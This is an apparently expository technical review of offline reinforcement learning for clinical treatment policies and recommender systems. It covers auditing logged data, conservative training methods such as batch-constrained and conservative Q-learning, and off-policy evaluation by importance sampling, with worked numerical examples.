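| | Doctors' most common action | Learned policy's action |
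|---|---|---|
| Fluid over four hours | 30 mL | 848 mL |
| Vasopressor, micrograms per kg per minute | None | 0.13 |
| Times doctors chose it | 161 | 6 |
| Survived | 148 | 6 |

The training method favored the aggressive treatment because its survival rate was 100%, compared with 92% for the usual one, and did not account for how few patients the 100% was based on. If the two treatments were equally good, all six patients given the aggressive one would still survive about 60% of the time. Six survivors out of six are also compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true death rate as high as 39%. Ruling out a death rate above the usual 8% would take about 36 survivors in a row. The original study removed actions with fewer than five examples in a state, so it kept this one, which had six.

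The same pattern appeared in other states. In the 100 states where the learned action was rarest, doctors had chosen it 6.4 times on average, compared with 154.5 times for their most common action. Those states made up 26% of the training data. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of them, but the policy recommended giving a vasopressor in 87 of the 100 states.

Counting how often each action appears in the whole dataset is a start, but it can hide actions that were rarely taken for particular kinds of patients. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* (Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) used data from 1.3 million diabetes visits in Singapore, with 13 possible actions. The most common, "no change", accounted for 64.0% of visits and the rarest for 0.01%, or about 130 visits. In the paper's sepsis data, with 25 actions, the most common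 accounted for 27.1% and the rarest for 1.9%. Those actions are more evenly spread, but the rarest could still have been given only to the sickest patients, leaving no evidence about how it affects anyone else.

Combinations of state and action with few records matter more the further the learned policy departs from the recorded decisions. Nambiar and colleagues trained two policies on the diabetes records. The one trained by deep Q-learning, with no restraint on unfamiliar actions, agreed with doctors at 1.5% of visits, while the one trained by conservative Q-learning agreed at 62.5%. Almost all the value of the unrestrained policy therefore depends on actions that doctors did not take at those visits.

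Doctors may treat similar patients so similarly that the records contain no different treatments to compare. Park, Sivaraman and Perer (2024), in *How Consistent are Clinicians?*, predicted changes in sepsis severity with and without treatment information, and found that including it did not significantly improve the predictions. The result is preliminary and doesn't mean that treatment has no effect, but the same comparison is easy to run on any dataset before training. If including treatment doesn't improve the predictions, there is reason to doubt that a learner can tell which treatment is better.

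Using coarser actions, permitting fewer actions, or deferring to the doctor reduces what the data must support. Creating more records does not reduce this requirement. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) supplements its sparse treatment categories with synthetic trajectories from generative models, but those models learned from the same few patients. Nambiar and colleagues resample rare actions so that a cautious training method won't ignore them. Their most aggressive version made the rarest diabetes action 776 times as frequent, so by their figures, fewer than 80 training visits became about 60,000. This may improve training, but the evidence still comes from the original visits.

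### Missing and faulty clinical data

A missing measurement in a hospital record often means that nobody was worried about the patient. *Missingness as Stability* (Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2019) cites an analysis by Agniel, Kohane and Weber of 272 common laboratory tests. For 86% of them, the presence of the test in a patient's record was associated with the odds of survival, whatever the result. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2026) reports that in intensive care, patients with more frequent measurements died more often and staff wrote more notes about sicker patients.

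Common ways of filling in missing values erase this signal. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering* carries the last value forward, or uses the median if there is no earlier value. A patient whose doctors saw no reason to measure lactate is then assigned the median lactate of the tested patients, who are probably sicker.

Fleming and colleagues tested the effect of keeping a flag in the state for each filled-in value, using records of 8,983 intensive care patients on heparin, a drug that prevents clots. Clotting time was steadier when doctors had left out certain other tests. It typically changed by 27 seconds between the readings before and after if one such test was missing, and by 35 seconds if it was present. Adding the flags raised the learned policy's estimated value under all four evaluation methods, on one of them from −0.547 to −0.504, but the differences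 were not statistically significant. Flags are easy to add, so they are worth including. However, they reflect the habits of one hospital's staff, and their meaning would change as soon as the hospital required a daily blood panel for everyone.

Dropping incomplete records also distorts the data. *TECM* (2025), a study of heparin in surgical sepsis, discarded every four-hour window that lacked a documented dose or any measurement needed for the organ-failure score. The remaining windows will tend to come from closely watched patients. If an analyst then joins the windows on either side of a gap, twelve hours of illness can look like one step.

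#### Errors in the recorded treatment

The usual pipeline treats a missing treatment entry as a lower dose. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) warns that this shifts the estimated value of every action. Late charting causes similar errors by assigning a dose to the wrong time window.

In *Learning from the Unseen*, Bian, Zhou and Cui (2026) measured the effect of misrecorded actions in three simulations with two possible actions, where the record was wrong 5%, 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. Five standard evaluation methods were biased throughout, and in two of the simulations the bias grew with the error rate. Their proposed method uses what happened next to estimate which treatment staff actually gave. If the chart shows no fluid but the patient's state changes as it usually does after fluid, the method raises the probability that someone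 gave it.

They then compared three fluid policies on 500 sepsis stays, scoring each by its discounted total of organ-failure points, where lower is better. A standard method scored them almost equally: 66.3 for always giving fluid, 66.9 for giving it above a severity threshold and 67.2 for never giving it. The corrected figures were 62.1, 65.9 and 68.6, which put always giving fluid clearly ahead. One assumption about record-keeping made this large difference, but the result doesn't justify giving everyone fluid. Nobody knows what those patients actually received, and the correction assumes that, for a given recorded state and true treatment, charting errors are unrelated to what happens next. A nurse who charts late because a patient is suddenly collapsing could break that assumption. Comparing charts with pump logs for even a few dozen stays would let a team estimate the actual error rate.

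#### Patients who leave the record

Wang, Xu and colleagues found in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) that about 72% of the patients in a sepsis dataset had incomplete trajectories, mostly because they left intensive care early. Standard estimates remain sound if the recorded history fully explains who leaves, but they can be biased if leaving depends on something unrecorded, such as how well the patient will soon be. An auditor cannot tell from the data alone which case applies.

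Wang and colleagues took 4,490 complete trajectories and deleted the later parts of some, more often when the patient was alert and stable. The estimated value of the doctors' own policy fell from 1.075 to 0.504. Giving more weight to the remaining patients who resembled the missing ones raised it to 0.988, though this was an easy test because the correction used the same measurements that governed the deletions. The estimates for three learned policies fell by similar amounts and the ranking of all four stayed the same, so the risk here was in trusting the estimated values themselves. In a separate simulation, confidence intervals became less reliable with more data. Intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so 90% of the time with 500 trajectories and 82% with 1,000.

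Researchers also cut trajectories short themselves. The AI Clinician's pipeline stopped each one after 20 four-hour steps and attached the patient's eventual survival or death, as if the stay had ended there. Ji and colleagues found that the resulting model predicted discharge far too early. In its simulations, 53% of surviving patients were discharged while still on vasopressors, compared with 5% in the training records. A pipeline should mark a shortened trajectory as unfinished and use the estimated value of its last state in place of a final reward.

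#### Changes over time and between versions

A record's date can be a confounder when treatment and other aspects of care change together. If a hospital adopts a guideline calling for less fluid in the same year that it hires more nurses, and deaths fall, less fluid can look like the cause even if the extra nurses were responsible. The date then belongs in the state or in the rule for selecting records. Recording practices change too. Lu and colleagues used only admissions from 2008 to 2012, when the intensive care units had a system that logged treatments in more detail. Zhao recommends testing on later years and other hospitals, because a random split puts old and new practice in both the training and test sets, which hides the change.

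Many of these decisions have more than one defensible answer. Lu and colleagues took a standard sepsis method and varied one choice at a time: whether the state included past treatment, the length of the time window, the reward, the type of network that summarised the history, and the random seed used in training. The learned policy was sensitive to all of them. The seed has no clinical meaning, so doctors have little reason to consider a recommendation that changes with it. The audit should produce several plausible versions of the dataset so that the team can later check which recommendations hold in all of them.

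### User logs

In a recommender log, earlier software made the choices that doctors make in medical records. It showed videos that it predicted the user would watch, so those videos differed from the rest before anyone saw them, and the software's predictions confound any comparison between the two groups. Users also can't react to something that never appeared, and many react only when they are pleased. In an example from Wang and colleagues, if people who dislike horror films don't rate them, horror and comedy can both average five stars, and a policy will recommend them equally to everyone.

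Page position distorts clicks in a way that a simple model can describe:

$$P(\text{click}) = P(\text{user looks at the slot}) \times P(\text{click}\mid\text{looks})$$

Suppose users click a song in the top slot on 18% of visits and another song in the fifth slot on 9%. If they look at the top slot on 90% of visits and the fifth on 30%, the click rates among those who looked are 20% and 30%, so the song in the fifth slot is the better one. A platform can estimate how often users look at each slot by randomly swapping the same songs between slots. This correction assumes that looking depends only on the slot, which is false when a striking cover attracts attention.

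Most logs mix the output of several systems. If one serves newcomers and another serves loyal users, who click more on everything, the items the second system shows most will look better than they are. The probability of showing an item, called its propensity, also has to account for every system. If 70% of requests go to a system that picks a video with probability 10%, and the rest go to one that picks it with probability 2%, the video's propensity is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2%, or 7.6%. Filtering out some videos afterwards changes the propensities again, so the software should save the probabilities that apply after filtering.

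Bots and faulty code add events that no user caused, or lose real ones. A script that replays one song all night can make it look like a hit. An app that crashes may never send its last few events, so a video that someone was enjoying looks abandoned. The saved probabilities can be checked against what the system showed. If they are correct, a video should have appeared in about 10% of the cases where the system gave it a 10% chance. A mismatch points to a fault in the logging or in the saved probabilities.

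### Saved propensities and randomised traffic

A saved propensity can remove confounding even when the reason for the choice is lost. Suppose a computer had assigned the useless drug at random, with probability 80% for severe patients and 20% for mild ones, and had saved the probability each time. Someone then deletes the severity column. The analyst divides each death by the saved probability of the action that the patient received:

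$$\text{treated: } \frac{160}{0.8}+\frac{10}{0.2}=250 \qquad\qquad \text{untreated: } \frac{40}{0.2}+\frac{40}{0.8}=250$$

Both figures are 250 deaths per 1,000 patients, which is the correct rate of 25%. This works because only a random draw decides who gets the drug once the probability is set. It is the only safeguard in the audit that deals with reasons nobody thought to record.

Recording the probability with which the system chose each action takes little storage or computation, but it helps only if the actions of interest had probabilities above zero. A recommender that always shows its top-ranked video has a propensity of 1 for that video and 0 for the rest, so even a perfect log of these probabilities provides no evidence about how users would respond to the other videos. Platforms therefore need to choose at random for a small share of recommendations.

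Randomising part of the traffic reduces watch time. If users watch a normal recommendation for 40 seconds and a random one for 10 (invented but plausible figures), randomising 1% of traffic lowers average watch time by 0.75%. At the lower rate of Kuaishou's two-week experiment, the loss would be about 0.3%. Drawing random videos from a few hundred plausible ones instead of the whole catalogue reduces the loss and keeps out unsuitable material, but then the log supports conclusions only about that pool.

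Random traffic also provides less usable evidence than its volume suggests. A platform that makes 10 million recommendations a day and randomises 1% of them collects 100,000 random records. If each video is drawn at random from a set of 200, only about 500 records will match what a given candidate policy would have shown. Matches over several recommendations in a row are far rarer, so this traffic is much better for judging single choices than whole sessions.

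Hospitals can seldom randomise treatment, because choosing a vasopressor dose at random is acceptable only where doctors are truly uncertain which dose is better. Phone-based health programmes can randomise more freely, and Zhao asks researchers who do to report the probabilities they used and the conditions under which a message could be sent.

For ordinary care, analysts have to estimate propensities from the recorded state, so the estimates can reflect only the reasons that someone wrote down. In the drug example without the severity column, half the patients received the drug, so the estimated propensity is 50% for everyone. Dividing by this propensity gives the same false gap, with 340 deaths per 1,000 treated patients and 160 per 1,000 untreated.

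## Training a policy that stays close to the data

Even records that pass an audit contain only a handful of cases for some combinations of state and action. Standard reinforcement learning tends to favor these combinations, so offline methods restrain it in some way.

### Why Q-learning fails on a fixed record

Most of these methods estimate a *Q-value*, written Q(s, a). It is the total discounted reward to expect if someone takes action *a* in state *s* and the policy makes every later decision. *Q-learning* goes through the records many times. For each recorded step, with reward *r* and next state *s′*, it moves Q(s, a) towards the target

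$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The finished policy takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

The problem is that the maximum covers every action available in the next state, including those that doctors rarely took there. A neural network still estimates values for these actions by extrapolating from cases that may not be similar. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup call the resulting mistake *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018). The estimates can be too high or too low, but taking the maximum favors those that are too high. For example, suppose ten treatments each save 70% of patients and the records hold four cases of each. There is a 94% chance that at least one treatment will have a recorded survival rate of 100%.

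Each update then passes the error back to earlier steps. Suppose the values are chances of survival, and in some state action A has an estimated value of 0.70 based on 900 cases, while action B has 0.80 based on 4. Q-learning chooses B and values the state at 0.80. If γ is 0.99, an action one step earlier that leads to this state gets a value of 0.79 instead of 0.69. Training now favours actions that bring patients to this state, where the policy will choose a treatment whose estimate is based on only four cases. The update at each earlier step also takes a maximum, which can add further error.

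In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program would try B, see worse results than expected and lower its estimate. Offline, the program cannot try B, so the error stays. Fujimoto and colleagues demonstrated this on a simulated hopping robot. They trained two programs with the same method on the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was being collected. The one that did not control the robot did much worse in every trial. When they trained a program on a million steps from an expert, it soon began choosing actions the expert had not taken, its value estimates diverged and it failed to learn.

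A simple remedy is to subtract a penalty for thin evidence. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so the penalty can be 0.5 divided by that square root:

$$A:\; 0.70 - \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{900}} \approx 0.68 \qquad\qquad B:\; 0.80 - \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{4}} = 0.55$$

The choice reverses, and B would need 19 cases with the same average to be chosen again. The 0.5 is a judgment, and with 0.2 instead, B would still be slightly ahead.

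Counting cases works when a team has sorted patients into a few dozen states. With continuous measurements, almost no two patients share a state, which leaves too few cases to count, so researchers have found other ways to keep the policy close to the data.

### Imitation

The most cautious method is *behavioural cloning*, which ignores rewards and fits the policy π to the recorded actions by maximizing the sum of log π(a | s). It assumes that the past decisions were good. In Fujimoto and colleagues' robot tests, cloning did best on expert data but poorly when the expert's actions were random 30% of the time and noisy the rest. Cloning is a useful baseline because there is no reason to use reinforcement learning if the treatment policy it learns cannot beat a copy of the doctors.

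A variant gives more weight to decisions that turned out well. Liang and Vlassis (2022), in *Local Policy Improvement for Recommender Systems*, maximize

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{(r_i - g(s_i))/\beta}\,\log \pi(a_i\mid s_i)$$

where *g(s)* can be the average reward in that state. The formula comes from maximizing expected reward minus a penalty, set by β, for moving away from the old recommender's probabilities. In the ideal solution, each old probability is multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If the old system showed a video 1% of the time, and that video earns a reward of 1 while everything else earns 0, the new probability is 2.7% with β at 1 and 60% with β at 0.2.

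Liang and Vlassis's method needs no propensities, whereas the importance weighting used at YouTube relies on estimated ones. They found that importance weighting tends to move too far from the old policy, with no easy way to control how far. Their method assumes that the old recommender was decent. It suits platforms that retrain often, since many small improvements can add up.

### Batch-constrained Q-learning

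Batch-constrained Q-learning keeps the Q-learning target but takes the maximum only over actions that appear in the records for that state:

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'\,:\,(s',a')\in \text{records}} Q(s',a')$$

Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always leads to the same result, which does not hold for patients. When results vary by chance, the policy can still choose an action recorded only once, although one case is far too few to estimate that action's value.

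*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues, 2019) describes a stricter version for problems with a short list of actions. It first trains a model of how often the behaviour policy takes each action, then drops any action whose probability, divided by that of the most common action, does not exceed a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary Q-learning and a threshold of 1 gives imitation. The paper uses 0.3. In the sepsis state that Ji and colleagues examined, doctors had chosen the AI Clinician's aggressive treatment 6 times and their usual one 161 times. That ratio is 0.04, so a threshold of 0.3 would have removed the aggressive treatment.

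The method beat every alternative tested on nine Atari games, using ten million recorded steps from one partly trained program. On most games, though, it only matched how that program played without its deliberate random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this as closer to robust imitation than to true reinforcement learning. The same limit may also apply in hospitals where doctors all treat similar patients alike.

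The rule also applies its threshold to an action's share of visits, regardless of the number of cases. It may therefore reject an action that doctors took in 3,000 of 100,000 visits (3%) but accept one they took in two of five.

### Conservative Q-learning

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but push down values that look too good. Averaged over the records, a common version of their method minimizes

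$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{records}}\,[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(Q(s,a)-\text{target}\big)^2$$

The squared term is the usual fit to the Q-learning target. The α term lowers the value of actions that a policy based on the current Q-values would choose more often than the records show, and raises the value of actions it would choose less often. With values of 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, a policy that picks actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$ would choose B 52% of the time. Doctors chose B in only 4 of 904 cases (0.4%), so the α term lowers B's value and raises A's.

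Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the policy's estimated value is no higher than its true value, allowing for sampling error. The guarantee covers the policy's average in each state, so the estimate for a single action can still be too high. Levine and colleagues explain that a penalty that only lowers values makes the estimates far too low, which is why the formula also raises the values of recorded actions. The α needed for the guarantee shrinks as the data grow, so an α that suits a small dataset can be needlessly strict on a large one.

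#### When one action dominates the records

The diabetes records studied by Nambiar and colleagues show a possible drawback of this strictness. Doctors chose "no change", by far their most common decision, even at 51% of visits where the patient's HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose, was above the 7% target. Some of those patients may have had good reasons to stay on the same treatment, but others may have stayed on it because the appointment was rushed. A cautious method will copy both kinds of decision.

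The researchers tried a smaller α and, separately, resampled the training data so that every action appeared equally often. Their reward function adds 1 point for reaching the HbA1c target and subtracts 2 points for severe hypoglycemia and 4 for complications or death.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Stepped up treatment when HbA1c was above 7% | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | 40% | −6.7 |
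| Deep Q-learning, no restraint | 1.5% | 98% | −3.1 |
| Conservative, α = 1 | 63% | 38% | 3.7 |
| Conservative, α = 0.1 | 51% | 58% | 5.5 |
| Conservative, actions resampled equally | 41% | 76% | 5.7 |

The first two columns are solid evidence of how the policies behave. Without restraint, the method stepped up treatment for almost everyone, and with full restraint it did so slightly less often than the doctors. The estimated values in the last column are much weaker evidence. The doctors' estimated value had a standard deviation of 3.5 points across three random splits of the data, and the estimates for the conservative policies in the table varied by 0.4 to 1.0. On sepsis data, the gains from resampling were small compared with this kind of variation. The study supports using some restraint but does not establish how much is best.

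### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoid valuing unrecorded actions at any point in training. Their method first fits a value V(s) for each state, using only recorded actions, by minimizing

$$\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}[Q(s,a) < V(s)]\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2$$

The bracketed indicator equals 1 when the Q-value is below V(s) and 0 otherwise. With τ at 0.5, V(s) is the average Q-value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to actions with Q-values above V(s), so V(s) rises towards the highest Q-value among the recorded actions. In the example with 900 cases of A and 4 of B, a τ of 0.9 gives the state a value of 0.704, compared with 0.80 under Q-learning. The four lucky cases have little effect until τ is very close to 1; at 0.999 the value is 0.78.

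The method then moves Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′). This step averages over what happened after each action. Without it, a patient's lucky recovery would raise a state's value just as a good decision would. The method trains the policy by weighted imitation, using Q(s, a) − V(s) in place of the reward above average.

The method assumes that the data include a good action in each important state, but no single patient needs to have been treated well throughout. It can combine one patient's well-managed first day with another's well-managed second day. Kostrikov and colleagues found that methods that only estimate the value of the behaviour policy and then improve on it once did very poorly on maze tasks that require this kind of combination.

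### Pessimistic reward models for recommendation

A recommender that can experiment often favours uncertain items, because showing them reveals whether they are good. A team with a fixed log gets no such feedback before release and needs the opposite rule. Chen and colleagues describe work by Jeunen and Goethals, who predict each item's reward with a Bayesian model that also gives the uncertainty of the prediction. Their system chooses the item with the highest lower bound,

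$$\hat r(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a)$$

where σ is the uncertainty and the team tunes *k*. With *k* at 1, a video with a predicted click rate of 12% and an uncertainty of 4 points scores 8%. It loses to one with a prediction of 10% and an uncertainty of half a point.

*Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (2022) reports that this rule robustly improves recommendations, and extends it from single items to ranked lists. The rule assumes that the model's uncertainty is realistic and, in the single-item version, that one recommendation does not affect the next. It also penalises new items, because their uncertainty is always high, so a platform that uses it still needs some randomised traffic to find out whether they are good.

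### Why caution does not correct confounding

All these methods account for sparse data, but they don't correct for confounding. In the audit example of a useless drug, the square-root penalty lowers each group's survival rate by about 2 points and leaves the false gap at 18 points. More data shrinks the penalty but not the gap. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* therefore uses pessimism for poor coverage and a separate adjustment for confounding. Staying close to the doctors' decisions limits the harm from confounding only because the policy changes fewer of them.

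### Action masks and handing back to a human

Conservative training makes forbidden actions rarer but does not rule them out. Nambiar and colleagues tested policies against four rules from clinical guidelines. Two bar starting certain drugs in patients with poor kidney function, one bars another drug class after pancreatitis, and one bars sulphonylureas in patients over 70. The conservative policy with α at 1 followed each rule at 98.7% to 99.7% of visits, compared with 88% to 94% for unrestrained deep Q-learning. An *action mask*, which blocks forbidden actions outright, prevents the remaining violations.

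The mask had almost no effect on the conservative policy. For the policy trained on equally resampled actions, it cut the rate of stepping up treatment from 76% to 69%, so some of that policy's escalations had depended on drugs it was not allowed to start. The researchers applied the mask only when choosing the action, not during training, so the Q-values could still include the value of forbidden actions.

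A policy can also leave the decision to a person. Fujimoto and colleagues describe SPIBB, a method that does this one action at a time. When an action has too few records in a state, the policy keeps the behaviour policy's probability for it and optimises only over the other actions. If the minimum is 20 cases, and doctors in some state waited 140 times, gave a low dose 50 times and gave a high dose 10 times, the policy leaves the high dose at 5%. It gives the other 95% to either waiting or the low dose, whichever has the higher value.

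Software on a ward cannot sensibly recommend a high dose at random one time in twenty. A more practical rule is to recommend a new action only if the lower bound on its value exceeds the estimated value of the usual action. Lee and colleagues' rule defers based on how much the choice of action matters. This reduces needless alerts, which staff learn to ignore, but it does not test whether there is enough evidence. In a state with few records, the estimated difference between actions can be large and entirely false, so a system also needs to check the amount of evidence.

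### Choosing settings without a live test

Every method above has a setting for how closely the policy stays to the data, and the results also depend on the size of the network and when training stops. In games, researchers try many versions and keep the one that plays best. For medicine, *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tang and Wiens, 2021) instead proposes training each version on one part of the records, estimating its value by off-policy evaluation on another part, and keeping the version with the highest estimate.

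Tang and Wiens compared four evaluation methods on a simulated sepsis task, where they could check each method's ranking of candidate policies against the policies' true performance. Fitted Q-evaluation produced the best ranking, but it needs a new model for every candidate, whereas importance weighting needs only one model of the doctors' behaviour for all candidates. They therefore suggest using a less computationally demanding method to discard weak candidates and fitted Q-evaluation to choose among the rest.

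The evaluation method also has settings, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) notes that using fitted Q-evaluation to choose a policy leaves them untuned. *Offline Policy Evaluation via Mixed Bellman Residuals and Adaptive Critic Representations* (2026) tunes an evaluator by checking on held-out trajectories how consistent its values are from one step to the next, but still treats the choice of settings as a separate, unsolved problem. Another option is to build a simulator from the logs and try each setting in it. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) does this for programs that will keep learning after release, though the simulator's accuracy is again limited by the coverage of the logs.

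Choosing the policy with the highest of many noisy estimates also repeats Q-learning's overestimation error, because the chosen policy's estimate is likely to be too high. A team therefore needs a final set of records not used for training or selection. Lee and colleagues reserved all their 2019 records for this. To reduce the role of chance in selection, they averaged each setting's results over ten random splits of the earlier data. They also rejected any policy whose effective sample size fell below a cutoff.

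### The loop diuretic policy

The pipeline of Lee and colleagues combines the batch constraint with a penalty on uncertain states and actions, then hands unimportant states back to the doctors. When they removed the hand-back step, every policy had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation data. When they kept it but used a single data split and a single definition of the states, the worst resulting policy had an estimated death rate of 7.5%, compared with 6.2% for the doctors and an estimated 5.7% for the full pipeline.

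The policy differs from the doctors' majority choice in only two states. In both, it always gives the diuretic, which doctors gave about a third of the time. Among the 2,152 hospitalisations in 2019 that passed through either state, the estimated death rate falls from 3.8% to 2.2% under the policy, a drop of 1.6 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 2.8. Across all 6,805 hospitalisations that year, the drop is 0.5 points, and the interval just includes zero. Both estimates amount to roughly 35 fewer deaths.

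Nobody has tested the policy on patients. The effective sample size for the smaller group was 550, which is respectable, but that reflects the estimate's precision and does not rule out confounding. Patients in the two states were older than average, with mildly impaired kidneys and blood results that suggested excess fluid. The researchers think the kidney problems could explain why doctors withheld the drug. If doctors were also responding to something the record lacks, such as a patient looking dehydrated, the patients who went without the drug were not comparable with those who got it. The estimate identifies a group of patients worth studying in a trial, and Lee and colleagues present it as a preliminary step towards one.

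## Estimating a new policy's value from old records

The 2.2% death rate that Lee and colleagues give for the loop diuretic policy comes from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's *value*. This is the average total reward the policy would earn if people followed it.

### One decision

Suppose an app's old system picked items at random and showed item B in 10% of 10,000 views. Users clicked on B 80 times. If the app always showed B, the estimated click rate would be

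$$\frac{80}{0.1}\times\frac{1}{10{,}000} = 8\%$$

Each click counts ten times because the new policy would show B ten times as often. This is *importance sampling*. It gives every record an importance weight, which is the candidate policy's probability π of the recorded action divided by the behaviour policy's probability μ, and then averages the weighted rewards:

$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i, \qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a_i\mid s_i)}{\mu(a_i\mid s_i)}$$

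The weight is 10 for each view of B and 0 for every other view. The estimate is right on average if the propensities are correct, if the old system had some chance of taking every action the candidate might take, and if the recorded state includes everything that influenced both the action and the outcome. The app meets the last condition because it chose at random. With only 80 clicks, the estimate is still uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.3% to 9.7%.

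The random draw adds some avoidable noise. Suppose the system happened to show B 1,050 times and users clicked 84 times. The click rate per showing is still 8%, but the formula gives 8.4%. *Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records, which restores the 8%:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{840}{10{,}500} = 8\%$$

### Eighteen decisions

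For a whole trajectory, the weight is the product of the ratios at every step. With $G_i$ as the discounted total reward of trajectory *i*, the two estimates become

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \hat V_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i G_i, \qquad \hat V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Three days of intensive care, divided into four-hour steps, involve 18 decisions. If the candidate policy names a single action in each state, a trajectory gets a weight of 0 if the doctors chose a different action even once. When clinicians choose the candidate's action with probability 0.9 at each step, 15% of trajectories match throughout, and each gets a weight of 6.7. When the probability is 0.5, about 4 in a million match, and each would get a weight of 262,144. The 18,377 sepsis stays that Sun and Tang used would probably not include a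 single match in that case.

Ordinary importance sampling is still right on average in such a case, but only because it gives 0 in nearly every dataset and an extremely large number in the rest. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) reports a test on sepsis records, with a reward of 100 for survival and −100 for death. The unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. Weighted importance sampling always stays within the range because it averages rewards that patients actually received. It is biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. If only one trajectory matches, the weighted estimate is that patient's outcome.

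*Per-step* importance sampling weights each reward by the choices made up to that point and ignores later ones, since a dose at midnight cannot have changed a glucose reading at noon:

$$\hat V_{\text{per-step}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\sum_t \gamma^{t}\, w_{i,t}\, r_{i,t}$$

Here $w_{i,t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step *t*. With agreement of 0.9 at each decision, 73% of trajectories contribute to the estimate of the reward after the third decision, and 15% contribute after the eighteenth. Weighting each reward this way helps with insulin, where every glucose reading brings a reward, but not when the only reward is survival at the end of the stay.

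*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) also describes a marginalised form of importance sampling. It replaces the product of per-step ratios with a single ratio, which divides how often the candidate policy would reach a given state and action at a given step by how often the behaviour policy did. This avoids multiplying ratios over time, but the analyst has to estimate which states patients would reach under a policy that nobody has followed.

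Gottesman and colleagues found that, of their 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had nonzero weight under the learned policy. Those patients had stayed for 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for patients overall. Even under a policy that always took the doctors' most common action, only 167 patients had nonzero weight. Patients with short stays are more likely to keep some weight because there are fewer chances for the policy to disagree with their doctors, so the estimate relies on atypical patients.

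The same filter is another reason why a policy of never treating patients can score so well. On a weighted per-step estimate, this policy seemed to outperform every other, including the doctors' own. Only patients who had received neither fluids nor vasopressors kept any weight, and they were less ill to begin with. In principle, giving large weights to severely ill patients who went untreated would correct for this, but the records had almost no such patients.

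### Effective sample size

A few trajectories can dominate an estimate even when many have non-zero weights. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends the usual formula as a check on logged user data:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

For five trajectories with weights 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size is 14² / 104, or about 1.9. Equal weights would give 5. The first trajectory has 71% of the total weight, so the estimate is about as reliable as one from two patients. In the app example, 1,000 views with a weight of 10 and 9,000 with a weight of 0 give an effective sample size of 1,000.

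Papers define effective sample size differently. Gottesman and colleagues count the patients with non-zero weight. That count is never smaller than the figure from the formula and can be much larger, so their count of 25 is the most the formula could give.

Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, treats importance sampling as usable only when the effective sample size is at least 10% of the records. In the paper's stroke registry, it was 0.21%. To reach 10% over 18 steps, doctors would have to choose a fixed candidate policy's action about 88% of the time. The threshold is a useful but crude warning because it ignores absolute sample size. An effective sample of 20 from 200 patients meets it, while 1,000 from 100,000 does not.

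A large effective sample size also does not prove that the remaining patients are the right ones for judging the policy. The formula uses only the weights, so a policy of never treating could have a fairly large effective sample size even if only mild cases remained. Gottesman and colleagues advise examining the whole distribution of weights. It would also help to tabulate how ill the most heavily weighted patients were and how long they stayed.

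### Softened policies and estimated propensities

A common way to avoid zero weights is to *soften* a policy that always picks one action. Tang and Wiens describe the usual method, which gives the chosen action probability 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the other actions. With ε = 0.01 and 25 actions, each of the others gets a probability of about 0.0004.

Every trajectory now has some weight, so counting the non-zero weights is meaningless. The gain in information is small, because a trajectory with one disagreement has about 1/2,400 of the weight of one that agrees throughout when their propensities are similar. The formula for effective sample size accounts for this difference.

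Softening also changes which policy the analyst is evaluating. If ε is the chance of a randomly chosen treatment at each step, 17% of patients would get at least one such treatment over 18 steps with ε at 0.01, and 85% would with ε at 0.1. Tang and Wiens found that 0.1 worked best in their simulation for choosing among policies by weighted importance sampling. A setting that is good for ranking policies can therefore give the value of a policy that no hospital would use.

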